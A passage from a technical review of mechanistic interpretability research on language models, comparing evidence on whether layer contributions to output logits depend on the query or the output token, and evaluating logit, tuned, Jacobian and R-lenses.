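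- A *prediction neuron* raises a small set of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- A *suppression neuron* lowers such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A *partition neuron* divides the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

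The patterns are visible in the statistics of the list. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, which means a few scores lie far from the rest. These extreme scores are positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance because they affect most of the vocabulary.

The neurons were arranged by depth in a very similar way in all five copies. Prediction neurons became common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 percent of the way through the network, and their number rose at the point where the logit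 lens began to approach the model's final prediction quickly.

This is probably the best reason to expect token profiles with a stable shape. If the neurons that raise the logits of years are at 85 percent depth and those that lower them are in the last layers, the logit of "1970" might rise and then fall on any query where it is a candidate.

But this classification is based entirely on the weights, and how active a neuron is depends on the query. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years is therefore most active where a year is likely. Gurnee and colleagues think that the promoting and suppressing neurons act as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel, giving a better-calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next. Most of these neurons would presumably be barely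 active on a recipe. By the formula above, a neuron that is inactive on most queries has a small token share, however few tokens it affects.

Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts prediction and suppression neurons in these models, but treats the counts as secondary because they can't change from one pass to the next. The residual stream does change, so the same neurons can contribute different amounts on each pass.

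### Neurons that push against the last input token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons with an even simpler trigger in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These "token detectors" fire when the current input token is one of a few variants of a word, whatever came before it. The largest model has 5,351 of them. More than 80 percent lower the score of the token that triggers them. For example, a neuron in layer 5 detects "weather", lowers that token's score and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions".

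A token detector responds to an input token, so its push depends on the query. It looks like evidence that the output token drives the push because almost nothing else in the query affects it. The neuron lowers the score of "weather" because that word has just appeared in the text, and it does not activate on other queries.

An analysis of variance classifies this push differently depending on the sample. If the queries end in different tokens, a detector for "is" fires on only some of them, and its push is mostly query-specific. If every query ends in "is", as in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", the detector fires every time and its whole effect counts as token share. This is a side effect of ending all queries in the same token to hold the embedding term constant. That token share applies to queries that end in "is" and may disappear on others.

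### The same neuron can push in both directions

Unlike GPT-2 and OPT, most recent open models use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. A GPT-2 neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero, but a gated neuron's can be strongly negative, which makes the neuron subtract its output vector instead of adding it.

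Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo 7B that affects the logit of "when". If the residual stream contains time-related words but not yet "when", the neuron raises that logit. If it contains neither, the neuron lowers it. The neuron's output vector is the same in both cases. Calling it a "promoting" or "suppressing" neuron would be misleading, because the query determines the sign of its effect as well as the size. Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples partly for being easy to interpret, so other neurons may not follow such a clear pattern.

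Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat every gated neuron as two features with opposite output vectors. The input directions that trigger the two are roughly perpendicular, so unrelated texts can activate one neuron with opposite signs. They compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP block trained to be easier to interpret than the original. Most of the neurons that matched any transcoder features matched only a few, typically one for each sign.

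A neuron's token share is zero if its positive and negative activations balance, but often they don't. For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the strongest activation of one sign was much larger than the strongest of the other. So gating weakens the argument from fixed output vectors but doesn't rule out a constant push.

Models also differ in where suppression happens. Gerstner and Schütze found that, across 12 gated models, neurons that subtract the direction they detect are most common in the last layers. In GPT-2, such neurons appear mostly in earlier layers, and OPT's token detectors are in the first half of the network. The OPT study used a different definition, so the comparison is loose. A profile measured in GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to Llama or Gemma.

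Few neurons have a single clean list of related tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces a method that splits a neuron's weights into directions that each concentrate on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, individual neurons contained several such directions, for different concepts. Removing one direction could stop a neuron from promoting one concept while leaving the others intact. When a neuron fires because of one topic, it may therefore also promote tokens from a topic that isn't in the query. This still happens only on queries that activate the neuron.

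### No direct test so far

No published study seems to report that layer profiles follow the output token more than the query. Such a study would need each layer's contribution for every pair of query and token. Macocco and colleagues score tokens even where they are not ranked first, but only in the final vector. Gupta and colleagues follow predictions through the layers, but they use lens readings rather than layer contributions, and their part-of-speech results cover only top-ranked tokens.

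There is some evidence against this from knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a query. In the logit lens readings of *STEAM* (2025), the probability of the answer rose gradually across the layers for facts the model already knew, but sharply from the middle layers on for facts that an edit had inserted. If the answer token alone determined the layer contributions, it shouldn't matter how the model came to give that answer. This is only a hint, because lens probabilities are not layer contributions and the edit itself changes what some layers write.

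## The case that the query drives the layer contributions

A transformer's weights, including each token's unembedding vector, are the same for every query. If a model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to the next, the difference must come from what the layers compute from the text. The text determines how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier position, which vectors are at those positions, and how strongly each MLP neuron activates. The case for the query is that these attention weights, vectors and activations account for most of what a layer adds to a candidate answer's logit. The layers may also raise the logits of words like "the" by a constant amount, but the contributions that depend on the text outweigh this whenever another word fits better.

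Some share of the layer contributions must be specific to the query. Attribution and patching experiments also show which parts of the query a contribution depends on and how information from those parts reaches the answer.

### Splitting a contribution by input word

An attention block's output is a sum over positions, so the amount it adds to a logit is also a sum over positions. Ferrando and colleagues use this to trace the amount back to individual input words. Let $x_{\ell-1,j}$ be the residual stream at position $j$ when it enters layer $\ell$, let $\alpha_{h,j}$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to that position, and let $W_h$ be the matrix that the head applies. Leaving out biases and holding the normalization scale at its observed value, the block adds this amount to the logit of token $t$:

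$$u_t \cdot a_\ell = \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\; u_t \cdot (W_h\,x_{\ell-1,j})$$

Only $u_t$ and $W_h$ are the same for every query.

The formula gives an amount for each position, but after a few layers a position no longer stands for a single word, because attention has mixed in information from the words before it. To correct for this, Ferrando and colleagues use an earlier method of theirs, ALTI. It treats the vector at each position as a weighted average of the previous layer's vectors, with weights that add up to 1. Multiplying the tables of weights for successive layers gives $m_{j,s}$, the fraction of the vector at position $j$ that comes from input word $s$. If position $j$ adds $\Delta_j$ to the logit, then word $s$ adds

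$$\sum_j m_{j,s}\,\Delta_j$$

The full method, ALTI-Logit, sums this over all layers. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the output token is "time" and one of the input words is "upon". Two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". "Upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its contribution is $10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$.

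After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a higher logit than "have", and ALTI-Logit attributes the difference mainly to "report", although the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences where grammar or context determines which earlier word should decide the answer. They ranked the input words by contribution and scored each sentence as 1 divided by the deciding word's rank, so 1 means it ranked first and 0.5 means it ranked second. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 Small on some of the tests. "No mixing" is the same method without the ALTI correction, "erasure" deletes each word and measures the change in the output, and "gradient" measures how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding.

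| What the model must get right | ALTI-Logit | No mixing | Erasure | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people receives an object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Verb form, with another noun in between | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb form, with the subject about 16 tokens back | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Noun form directly after "this" or "these" | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
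| A noun that suits a passive verb, as in "hated by the" | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| "Also" rather than "ever" after "even" | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

ALTI-Logit does best when the deciding word is far away. Other methods beat it on some tests, and on the last one it does worse than a random ranking. The scores also measure agreement with grammar, which is not quite the same as finding the model's actual reasons. Still, when GPT-2 XL chose the wrong form, the deciding words had typically added less to the right form.

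ALTI-Logit doesn't trace MLP contributions back to input words, but Ferrando and colleagues examined some neurons separately. After "William described this", one neuron in GPT-2 raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". Another raises the logits of plural nouns relative to singular ones after "these" or "those". In both cases, the preceding word determines when the neuron has this effect.

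The evidence so far did not involve changing the model. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much of attention's direct contribution came from each of two conflicting instructions in the prompt. Rescaling what the attention heads read from each instruction often changed which one the model followed.

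Splitting contributions by input word differs from splitting them into a token share and a query-specific share. ALTI-Logit assigns every attention contribution, apart from biases, to some input word. If a head added 2 to the logit of "the" after any text, the method would still divide that 2 among the words of the current query.

### Moving a request from one prompt to another

Patching gives stronger evidence, because it changes part of the computation and measures the answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks that range from answering questions about a story to translating text and completing code. Each prompt combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the city where it takes place. Within a task, any request makes sense with any context.

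Suppose one prompt contains a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. Another contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. Variengien and Winsor ran the model on the prompt about Bob, but at one layer they replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from the Valencia prompt. The remaining layers could still read the story about Bob from the earlier positions.

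In Pythia 2.8B, replacing the vector before layer 13 changed nothing, so the model would still answer "Bob". Replacing it after layer 27 made the model give the other prompt's answer, "Valencia". Replacing it around layers 15 and 16 made the model answer "Paris", which is not the right answer to either original prompt. The copied vector carried the request for a city, and the later layers applied that request to the story already in the prompt. The model did this kind of recombination as accurately as it normally performed the task.

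This is hard to explain if each output token has its own fixed pattern of contributions. The vector came from a prompt that didn't mention Paris, yet the later layers raised "Paris" above "Bob" and "Valencia". With a different story, the same vector would have led to a different city.

The effect is also widespread. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks the model got right more than 70 percent of the time. In 98 of the 106 model-task pairs, the recombined answer reached at least 70 percent of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in the larger models. The patch also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the vector seems to represent the meaning of the request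 rather than its position or wording.

They also used the patch as a defense against misleading text. Pythia 12B got 15.5 percent of city questions right when the prompt included a repeated Russian sentence naming the wrong city. Copying in the vector from a single trusted prompt raised this to 97.5 percent.

The pattern is much less regular at the level of individual heads and MLP blocks. Variengien and Winsor listed the components of Pythia 2.8B that directly supplied more than 3 percent of the effect favoring the right answer. On average, two prompts shared only 18 percent of these components, while repeated measurements on the same prompt shared up to 83 percent. Some heads were specific to one city. For example, head 3 of layer 20 contributed substantially when the answer was "Valencia" but not for other cities.

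The head's contribution depends on the query, because the head reads "Valencia" from the story and adds little when the story has a different city. A sample of only the prompts answered "Valencia" would hide this dependence. A component can therefore be specialized for one output token without being evidence that the token, rather than the query, drives the layer contributions.

### Neurons that switch on other neurons

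In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3-8B combine several facts to answer a question. To name the country where Mark Trumbo's sport originated, for example, a model has to identify the sport as baseball along the way.

Their account has two roles for MLP neurons. A *value neuron* raises the log probability of the answer when the model adds the neuron's output to the residual stream. A *query neuron* helps activate a value neuron in a later layer, because its output vector has a large dot product with the value neuron's input weights. It need not raise the answer's log probability directly. ("Query" here means this activating role, not the input text.) In one example, the top tokens for a query neuron were unrelated to the question and included "retaliate" and "Himself", while those for a value neuron included "basketball"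 and "sports".

Yang and colleagues use "query-driven accumulation" to mean that the answer's score builds up through pairs of query and value neurons. The unnamed intermediate subject, here the sport, acts through query neurons, which activate value neurons a layer or two later. The value neurons then contribute information for the next step.

To test this in GPT-J, they disabled the 100 most important query neurons in each of two layers. Performance on two-step questions fell by 46.2 percent with the layer 16 neurons disabled and by 61.9 percent with the layer 18 neurons disabled. The number of active value neurons dropped from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, but by only 12 in the rest of the network. Direct logit attribution would miss the role of the query neurons because it measures only direct effects.

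Which query layers matter most is less certain than the effect itself. One part of the paper gives layers 16 to 18 for GPT-J, but the experimental settings list layers 3 to 8.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on a single prompt, "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". When they removed 27 neurons whose associated vocabulary included the correct token, only 3.2 percent of 1,000 sampled answers were right. When they instead removed 27 neurons that had high importance scores but no such link to the answer, accuracy was 59.4 percent.

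This shows that a small group of neurons can be critical for an answer, but not whether the query or the output token matters more. Yang and colleagues chose the neurons because they promote the correct token, so removing them should lower "basketball" wherever they are active. Removing a neuron that promoted "basketball" equally after every text would have had the same effect. To find out whether the neurons' effect depends on the query, they would have had to measure the 27 neurons on queries about other sports or about cooking. The experiment with query neurons is better evidence that the query drives the contributions, because it shows that activity in the value neurons depends on what earlier layers compute from the question.

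### Memory against supplied text is a different dispute

A model remembers that Apple developed the iPhone only in the sense that a query about the iPhone raises the logit for "Apple". Remembered facts and token shares are both stored in the weights, but a token share would also raise "Apple" after a question about volcanoes. Research on conflicts between memory and the prompt is therefore about two responses to the same query.

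In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set up this conflict with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, GPT-2 Small favored the supplied token, here "Google", 96 percent of the time. Pythia 6.9B favored the stored fact on about 30 percent of prompts.

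In GPT-2 Small, the logits of both the supplied token and the factual token rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15. The supplied token pulled clearly ahead only after the fifth layer, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than MLP blocks did. The stored fact first appeared at the subject's position. At the second "iPhone", the first MLP block raised the factual token's average logit from 0.90 to 1.93. This fits the idea that the subject's name triggers recall of the fact.

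Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70 percent of the attention contributions that favored the stored fact. They did this mostly by lowering the supplied token's logit rather than raising the factual one's. Both heads read from the position of the supplied word. That word differed from prompt to prompt, so the same heads lowered the logit of "Google" on one prompt and of another token on the next. If their contribution were a token share, they would lower the logit of "Google" whether or not the prompt mentioned it.

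Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the supplied word by 5, which raised the share of factual answers from 4 to about 50 percent. Changing three heads in Pythia also raised the share to about 50 percent. They chose the multiplier that gave the most factual answers, so the size of the gain may be somewhat overstated. But the intervention changed only how the models used one word in the query, and the weights and unembedding vectors stayed the same.

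Later models can have the opposite problem, ignoring a correct passage in favor of an outdated or mistaken memory. For example, a model may answer that Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme began in 1979 even though the prompt gives the correct date, 1980. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) examined 500 such conflicts with the logit lens. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. It lost the lead before the last layer in 154 cases and at the last layer in 128.

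Ma and colleagues attribute this to late MLP blocks that overwrite the passage's answer with a memorized one. Their correction picks a likely answer token from the passage, finds the MLP blocks whose output has a negative dot product with that token's unembedding vector, and cancels or reverses the negative part. On a test where the passages contradict what models have memorized, accuracy rose from 60.7 to 79.3 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 70.5 to 80.2 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

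The gains show that the correction works, but not that every block it changes was recalling a rival fact. The dot products are not centered, so a block that lowered every token's logit equally would also count as suppressing the answer, even though softmax ignores such a change. Raising the chosen token's logit makes it more likely in either case.

CoRect's method for picking the likely answer is more relevant to the question of token share. It runs the model once on the full prompt and once on the instruction alone, without the question or passage. It then favors tokens whose log probability is much higher with the full prompt, and adds a score for how strongly the model attends to each candidate in the passage. The instruction-only run gives a rough baseline of the model's preferences when there is no question to answer. Subtracting it should remove much of a constant preference for "the",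 but it shouldn't remove "1979", because nothing in the instruction points to that date. However, the baseline comes from a single text, not an average over many queries.

### A large effect of the query leaves the token share unknown

Suppose two invented models answer questions about the capitals of France and Italy. In both, the query-specific share puts "Paris" 10 ahead of "Rome" on French questions and 10 behind on Italian ones. The token share favors neither city in the first model, but in the second it favors "Paris" by 8 on every question.

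| Lead of "Paris" over "Rome" | French question | Italian question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constant preference | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Constant preference of 8 for "Paris" | 18 | −2 | 20 |

Both models answer every question correctly. Copying the final residual stream from an Italian question into a French one changes the answer and moves the lead by exactly 20 in both models. The experiment shows that the query matters, but it can't reveal that one model is strongly biased toward "Paris".

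This limit applies to much of the best evidence for the query. Variengien and Winsor measured a component's direct effect by replacing its output with its output on a prompt that asks a different question, which cancels anything the component writes on both prompts. They point out that their measure leaves out components that raise a set of tokens without relying on the context. For example, a component might raise "Bob", "Alice" and "John" whenever the question asks for a name. That component would still be responding to the question, so the contributions missing from their measure are not all token share.

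ORION would be a good place to make the missing measurements. Every request works with every context in its task, so the same city can be the right answer on some prompts, a wrong answer from the story on others, and absent from the rest. Recording each layer's centered contribution to every city on all these prompts would give both shares for that set of queries. Adding unrelated text would show whether a preference for "Paris" is general or appears only when the model is answering questions about stories.

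## Whether readings from intermediate layers can be trusted

Some of the evidence on both sides comes from lenses. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to show that frequent tokens lead in the early layers, and Ma and colleagues used the logit lens to find correct answers that later layers displaced. A lens reading estimates what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. The model never stops there, so the reading also depends on what the lens substitutes for the later layers. If that substitute favors common words, every reading will too, and the result could easily be mistaken for a token share.

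### What the logit lens leaves out

The logit lens skips the later layers, which amounts to assuming that they add nothing to the residual stream. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the lens as a special case of a method that splits a network's computation into explicit paths and a remainder, which is not guaranteed to be small.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens can be very unreliable at intermediate layers. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

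They also measured whether the lens favors some tokens overall. For each layer of GPT-Neo 2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased, even if it were wrong about individual texts. At most layers, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

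The logit lens is biased partly because the outputs of the later layers don't average to zero. A layer's average output determines its token share, so the lens misses the token share that the later layers will add. A few dimensions with very large values can also distort the reading, and the way the dimensions vary together drifts with depth, often changing sharply at the last layer. A token may therefore rise or fall in the readings on every query because the lens's bias changes from layer to layer.

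### How a trained lens can supply a prediction

The tuned lens corrects each layer with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $\beta_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell\, x_\ell + \beta_\ell)$$

The matrix translates from the layer's coordinates to those of the final layer. The constant stands in for the average output of the layers that the lens skips. Training adjusts only this correction and leaves the model alone. If $p(t \mid q)$ is the model's final probability for token $t$ and $\hat p_\ell(t \mid q)$ is the lens's, training minimizes the average KL divergence between them:

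$$\min_{A_\ell,\,\beta_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t p(t \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid q)}{\hat p_\ell(t \mid q)}\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. Its corrected readings were much less biased than those of the logit lens and predicted text better.

But this objective rewards the lens for matching the final output by any means, including a constant. Suppose a layer's vector contains no usable information about the text. The lens can then only give the same probabilities every time, and the loss is lowest when these equal the model's average output:

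$$\hat p_\ell(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\,p(t \mid q)\,\right]$$

For a good language model, this average is close to each token's frequency, so the top token would be something like "the" or a comma. The reading would look like a sensible early prediction even though the layer had not made one.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something close to this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing. When they removed the constant vector that the tuned lens adds for every text, it gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage at predicting the output in those layers came entirely from that vector.

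This weakens the evidence for frequent early guesses. Gupta and colleagues studied other models, so the result from Sonnet may not apply to them, but the same problem should arise wherever the early layers contain little information about the next token.

In later layers, the tuned lens can rank the final answer above an intermediate step. In one prompt from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, the model must identify Mars and then give its color. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The lens seems to detect what kind of answer is coming and output the most likely token of that kind, so an early reading of "red" doesn't mean the model has computed the color.

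Belrose and colleagues checked the tuned lens against the model's behavior. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's reading, replaced the activation along each one with its average, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the activations along the most important directions with values from other texts. The model's output tended to shift in the same way as the reading, and the match was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

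This is good evidence that the tuned lens responds to information the model uses, but it doesn't validate the constant $\beta_\ell$, because $\beta_\ell$ stays in the reading throughout and replacing an activation with its average removes only what varies between texts.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a check without a lens. In Pythia 6.9B, they copied the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they copied the vector in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in the later layers. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens showed the valid options filling the top ranks. This supports the readings on this task, but it doesn't test whether the early layers favor "the" on ordinary text.

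### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is based on cause and effect instead of on matching the output. Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The final residual stream at position $j$, which is either the same position or a later one, changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial x_{L,j}}{\partial x_{\ell,i}}\;\delta$$

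The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how each entry of the final vector responds to each entry of the earlier one. It differs between texts and positions because the layers in between are nonlinear. The J-lens uses its average over texts and over pairs of positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{q,\;i,\;j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,j}}{\partial x_{\ell,i}}\right]$$

The corpus consisted of 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read a layer, the lens multiplies the residual stream by this matrix and then applies the usual normalization and unembedding, with $W_U$ for the table of all unembedding vectors:

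$$\text{J-lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,x_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a small push along one direction raises the score of "France" by 1 on each of ten texts. It also raises the score of "Paris" by 4, but only on the one text with a question about a capital. Based on that text alone, the direction seems to mean "Paris". Averaged over all ten texts, however, "France" gains 1 and "Paris" gains 0.4. Averaging preserves the direction's general tendency to make the model say "France" and gives less weight to its effect on a single text.

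The J-lens's averaging resembles the averaging over queries that defines the token share, but the J-lens averages only the translation from a layer to the output. The vector $x_\ell$ still comes from the current query, so a J-lens reading is not a token share.

A J-lens direction also doesn't make its token more likely at every position. In one experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the prompt. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but the vector didn't make it say the word earlier in its reply.

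Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the averaged matrix estimates. Let $y$ be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. If the vectors at layer $\ell$ follow a normal distribution, then under mild conditions $J_\ell$ is exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of $y$:

$$J_\ell = \text{Cov}(y, x_\ell)\,\text{Cov}(x_\ell)^{-1}$$

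The best prediction also has a constant term, $\mathbb{E}[y] - J_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[x_\ell]$. The J-lens leaves this term out, so it has no trained constant that could fill an otherwise empty reading with common words.

Real activations are not normally distributed, and the later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both problems caused larger errors in layers further from the output, which may be why the J-lens works poorly in early layers. A few position pairs also dominate the average. Using only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

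A single matrix per layer may also be too coarse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster.

### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on cases where they knew what a good reading should contain. They wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the output, such as "Mars" in the question about its color. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and on passages that hint at an unnamed concept, but substantial on arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and text in other languages. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a period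 or a line break.

The ranking was very different for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider this an advantage, which makes sense because a lens that shows "Mars" will score worse on this test than one that already shows "red".

They also tested whether the model uses the directions each lens identifies. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping two concepts along their J-lens directions was also more likely to produce the answer that fits the new concept. This held in models of three sizes.

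Another experiment removed the ten leading J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. The strongest version reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but changed far fewer predictions on ordinary text. In the examples of changed predictions, the model's output remained fluent but was more generic and seemed not to reflect what the passage was about. If J-lens readings were mostly a constant preference for common words, removing them should have had the opposite effect. The content that the J-lens finds in these layers therefore seems largely specific to the query.

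How much the lenses agree depends on depth. The layer numbers below run from 0 at the start of Sonnet 4.5 to 100 at the end.

| Layers | What the readings show |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise, with no two lenses agreeing on the top token |
| 38–58 | The J-lens begins to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses |
| 62–92 | The logit lens also shows them and moves closer to the J-lens, while the tuned lens still favors the eventual output |
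| Last few | All three converge on the next token |

An experiment that didn't use a lens supports the boundary near layer 38. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that something changes at that depth, but not that the earlier layers contain nothing readable. The paper leaves that question open.

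In any layer, a word's absence from a J-lens reading is also only weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. Each J-lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens has no single direction for a concept like "prompt injection". After subtracting what random directions could explain, combinations of a few J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

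### Changing the backward pass

The R-lens, a later variant from 2026, gives clearer readings in early layers. Computing a Jacobian requires a backward pass, which works from the output to the chosen layer and multiplies the slopes along the way. Errors can build up over many layers. The R-lens keeps the same averaging and readout but changes three slopes:

1. *Normalization.* The backward pass treats the scale $s$ as a constant. Direct logit attribution makes the same simplification.
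2. *The nonlinear function.* Many MLP blocks use SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. The R-lens holds that factor fixed. At $z = 2$, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope is then 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The ordinary slope is 1.09, which would give 2.18.
3. *Gates.* When a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, $g$ and $u$, multiplying each one's slope by its value and adding the results gives $2gu$, twice the true output. The R-lens halves both slopes.

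These rules leave the model's computation unchanged. They divide up what a component actually produced instead of measuring how it would respond to a tiny change, so the resulting matrix is no longer an average of true Jacobians. Its directions need separate causal tests.

The R-lens's developers ran such a test on 30 multi-step questions. At the second-to-last token of each prompt, they removed the direction that the R-lens, the J-lens or the logit lens identified for the hidden concept, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They then compared accuracy over eight sampled answers per question. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the others in nearly every model. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their MLP weights for each token) when the direction was removed only in the first half of the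 layers.

Thirty questions is a small sample, and intervening on a direction that carries more of the activation will do more damage whatever the direction represents. But the result suggests that some of the noise in early J-lens readings comes from the lens rather than the model. For example, in the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" appeared at the position of "Jordan" by layer 4 with the R-lens, but only at layer 20 with the J-lens. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

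### A failed replication on GPT-2

One attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. On 60 prompts, the test compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model eventually put first. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, it did better at only 1 of 23 layers, and by a single rank. It was also worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead, a task that should have suited it better. At one layer of the small model, the gap was 8 to 9 nats (units of natural logarithm) at every distance.

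The implementation appears sound. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and small direct changes to the network confirmed the computed slopes.

The first of these tests doesn't contradict the original paper, where the J-lens also came last at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. The replication didn't look for hidden intermediate concepts or remove any directions from the model. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, but it still concerns the model's output rather than its intermediate steps.

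The replication also computed the average Jacobian from fewer texts, first 30 and then 150, compared with 1,000 in the original. This may not matter much, since ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5. The replication's models were also very small, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less to correct.

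Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but its output barely depended on the text. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The lens scored better because common tokens are often correct. The entries that were kept traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

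### Telling a frequency bias from a token share

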